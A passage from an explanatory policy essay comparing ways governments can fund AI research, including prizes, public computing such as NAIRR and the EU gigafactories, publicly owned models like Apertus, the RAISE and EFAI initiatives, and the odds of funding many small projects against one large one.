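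DARPA could judge that contest because it had planted the flaws itself. Nobody could run a similar contest for "an aligned AGI", although a narrower prize for detecting planted deception might work. Prizes also favour teams that can pay their own costs until they win. DARPA dealt with this by giving seven small companies $1 million each at the start.

Governments can also make advance purchase commitments, as the United States did for Covid-19 vaccines. In November 2025 Britain promised to spend up to £100 million on AI chips from British start-ups if the chips meet a set standard. The promise may achieve almost nothing, because a company that needs several hundred million pounds to design and manufacture a chip can't borrow much against its share of £100 million.

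### Public computing and publicly owned models

Shared public computing leaves the choice of research to the researchers. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers propose a project, and those selected get time on a federal supercomputer or free use of a company's cloud service or models. NSF reports more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026).

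*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that an operations centre in San Diego will run NAIRR with $35 million over five years. The money pays for coordination, training and a website where researchers can find available resources, but partners are left to provide most of the computing. In 2023 a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the whole resource. The published results are mostly counts of users, which don't measure what those users discovered.

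The European Union has 19 "AI factories", which are public computing centres, and in July 2026 it opened a competition for seven larger "gigafactories" with €10 billion in public money (eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*). The plan in 2025 was for each gigafactory to have around 100,000 of the latest chips, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025). If each chip does the work of two and a half H100s, the seven sites together would have the equivalent of 1.75 million H100s, slightly more than Colossus 2 in Tennessee has by itself.

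A government can also pay for a model and publish it. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its weights, training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which implies roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, under a third of GPT-4's and about an eightieth of Grok 4's. The wider research programme behind it has 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, plus time on a public supercomputer. Apertus was well behind the best models when it came out, but a hospital or court can inspect it fully and run it without depending on a foreign company.

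### A "CERN for AI"

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them wanted to pay for the largest accelerators alone. A "CERN for AI" would likewise be a shared laboratory, but European officials use the phrase loosely. In February 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the gigafactory partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) applies the phrase to RAISE, a "virtual institute" that links existing researchers.

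RAISE started in November 2025 with a €107 million pilot (CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*). Science|Business reported that some of the money may not reach projects until 2028 or 2029 because RAISE uses the EU's ordinary research grants. In October 2026, Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others pledged support, which can be models, computing or data (The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026)).

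*The RAISE trilemma*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that Europe has to choose between giving academics computing time, creating an ARPA-style agency and building a real frontier laboratory. RAISE attempts some of each. A network can coordinate grants, but a large training run needs a team within one organisation that can fix problems quickly. The Centre proposes a central hub for foundational research with a network of programmes around it.

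Seven countries have since launched a project that is closer to a real laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission on 2 December 2026 (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). It will combine public computing with private money and should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). About €800 million of that is private money spread over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, 2026). The governments have not yet settled what each will contribute (Paperjam's *IA*).

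EFAI's budget would be normal for a start-up. Ineffable Intelligence, a new London company, raised $1.1 billion in a single round, according to SPRIND. It is also unclear how EFAI would handle dangerous results. CERN can safely publish its findings because a reader can't build a collider from a physics paper, but anyone with enough chips can run a published model.

### The odds for twenty small projects

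Suppose a government can fund one large project with a 50% chance of success, or use the same money for twenty independent projects with a 10% chance each. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the chance of at least one success is 88%.

That advantage shrinks if the projects could all fail for the same reason. Suppose all twenty rely on the same idea about how to reach AGI, and there is a 50% chance that the idea is wrong. For each project to have a 10% chance of success overall, it must have a 20% chance if the idea is right. The chance that at least one project succeeds is then 99% if the idea is right and zero if it is wrong, or 49% overall. In the table, each project's overall chance is 10% unless otherwise noted.

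| Choice | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One large project | 50% |
| Twenty independent projects | 88% |
| Twenty, with a 20% chance of a shared fatal flaw | 74% |
| Twenty, with a 50% chance of a shared fatal flaw | 49% |
| Twenty independent projects, each so small that its chance is 3% | 46% |
| Twenty projects, all below the minimum size that could work | 0% |

The portfolio of twenty small projects is more likely to succeed than the large project if the small ones are independent and each has at least a 3.5% chance of success. A government could test for independence by asking each team what discovery would prove its approach wrong. If fifteen teams give the same answer, the government has fewer than twenty separate chances. SPRIND's ten teams seem fairly independent, since their approaches range from robotics to a model trained on the weights of other neural networks.

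Whether the projects are too small depends on the total budget. A twentieth of an Apollo-sized budget could buy a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2029, more than Colossus 2 could do in 100 days today. By contrast, the €3 million that a SPRIND team receives at first would buy fewer than a hundred H100s, even if the team spent nothing on salaries.

### Goals that suit each approach

A portfolio of smaller programmes suits the search for new methods, because early tests are cheap and everyone can copy a method that works. It also suits defences, such as tools that repair software, since a single success is useful even if the other teams fail. Evaluation benefits from several teams because one may notice a fault that another missed. Programmes to spread AI through the economy also need variety, because a farm and a hospital have different problems.

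The largest training runs and the strictest security may both need concentrated funding. A model that takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train can't be assembled from twenty models that each took a twentieth as much. A site that can resist a foreign intelligence agency's main effort needs guards, vetting and isolated networks however small it is, so twenty such sites could cost nearly twenty times as much as one.

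A government can also fund many teams first and concentrate money on a few of them later. SPRIND plans to help the three winners of a two-year competition, which began with ten teams, raise up to €1 billion each in 2028. That would be too late in a race that its sponsors expect to end in 2027.

### Wide use and resilience

Some scholars think that how widely a technology is used matters more than who develops it first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained power from the industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies. Germany led in much of the science around 1900, for example, but the United States trained far more ordinary engineers to use new machinery. On this view, a government would gain more from funding technical colleges and advice for small firms than from funding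 a larger training run. The Centre for Future Generations put AI use among EU firms at only 13.5%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about safety in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, so they favour making society more resilient. For instance, a city might give its water plant manual controls so that the plant keeps working during a cyberattack. They also warn that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure.

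Both arguments depend on how fast AGI takes effect. A one-year lead is worth little if factories take ten years to adopt the technology, but it could be worth a great deal if the leader's agencies could use the model within months to disable a rival's networks. Ding's historical cases took decades. Manual controls would not help much against a system that could outwit the people operating them, but resilience is useful in nearly every scenario short of that one, including those in which another country gets AGI first.

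### Thin budgets, leaks and halts

Politicians tend to spread money too thinly because each region wants a share. An informal call for gigafactories drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission. A law could set a minimum grant size, so that funding more projects would require more money.

Separate programmes also coordinate badly. Two teams may solve the same problem while nobody works on the next one, or build tools that don't work together. An office that tracks all the projects can reduce these problems, but if it starts approving every change of plan, the portfolio turns into a slow central project.

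Funding more projects raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but it also raises the chance of an accident. If each of twenty projects has an independent 2% chance of leaking a dangerous result, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. Most projects don't produce anything that dangerous, so the government could sort them by risk and move the few high-risk ones to secure sites.

Dangerous work is harder to stop across many programmes than in a single project. Suppose one team finds a cheap training method that makes models much better at designing viruses, and nineteen others are close to finding it. An ARPA-style manager can cancel a contract, and a public computing centre can cut off a user. But the government has no contract with most prize entrants, and it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. It would have to write the power to halt work into each grant, computing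 agreement and set of prize rules before the work starts, and name one official who can use that power across all of them. Even then, the official could not stop a company or foreign laboratory that had not taken government funding.
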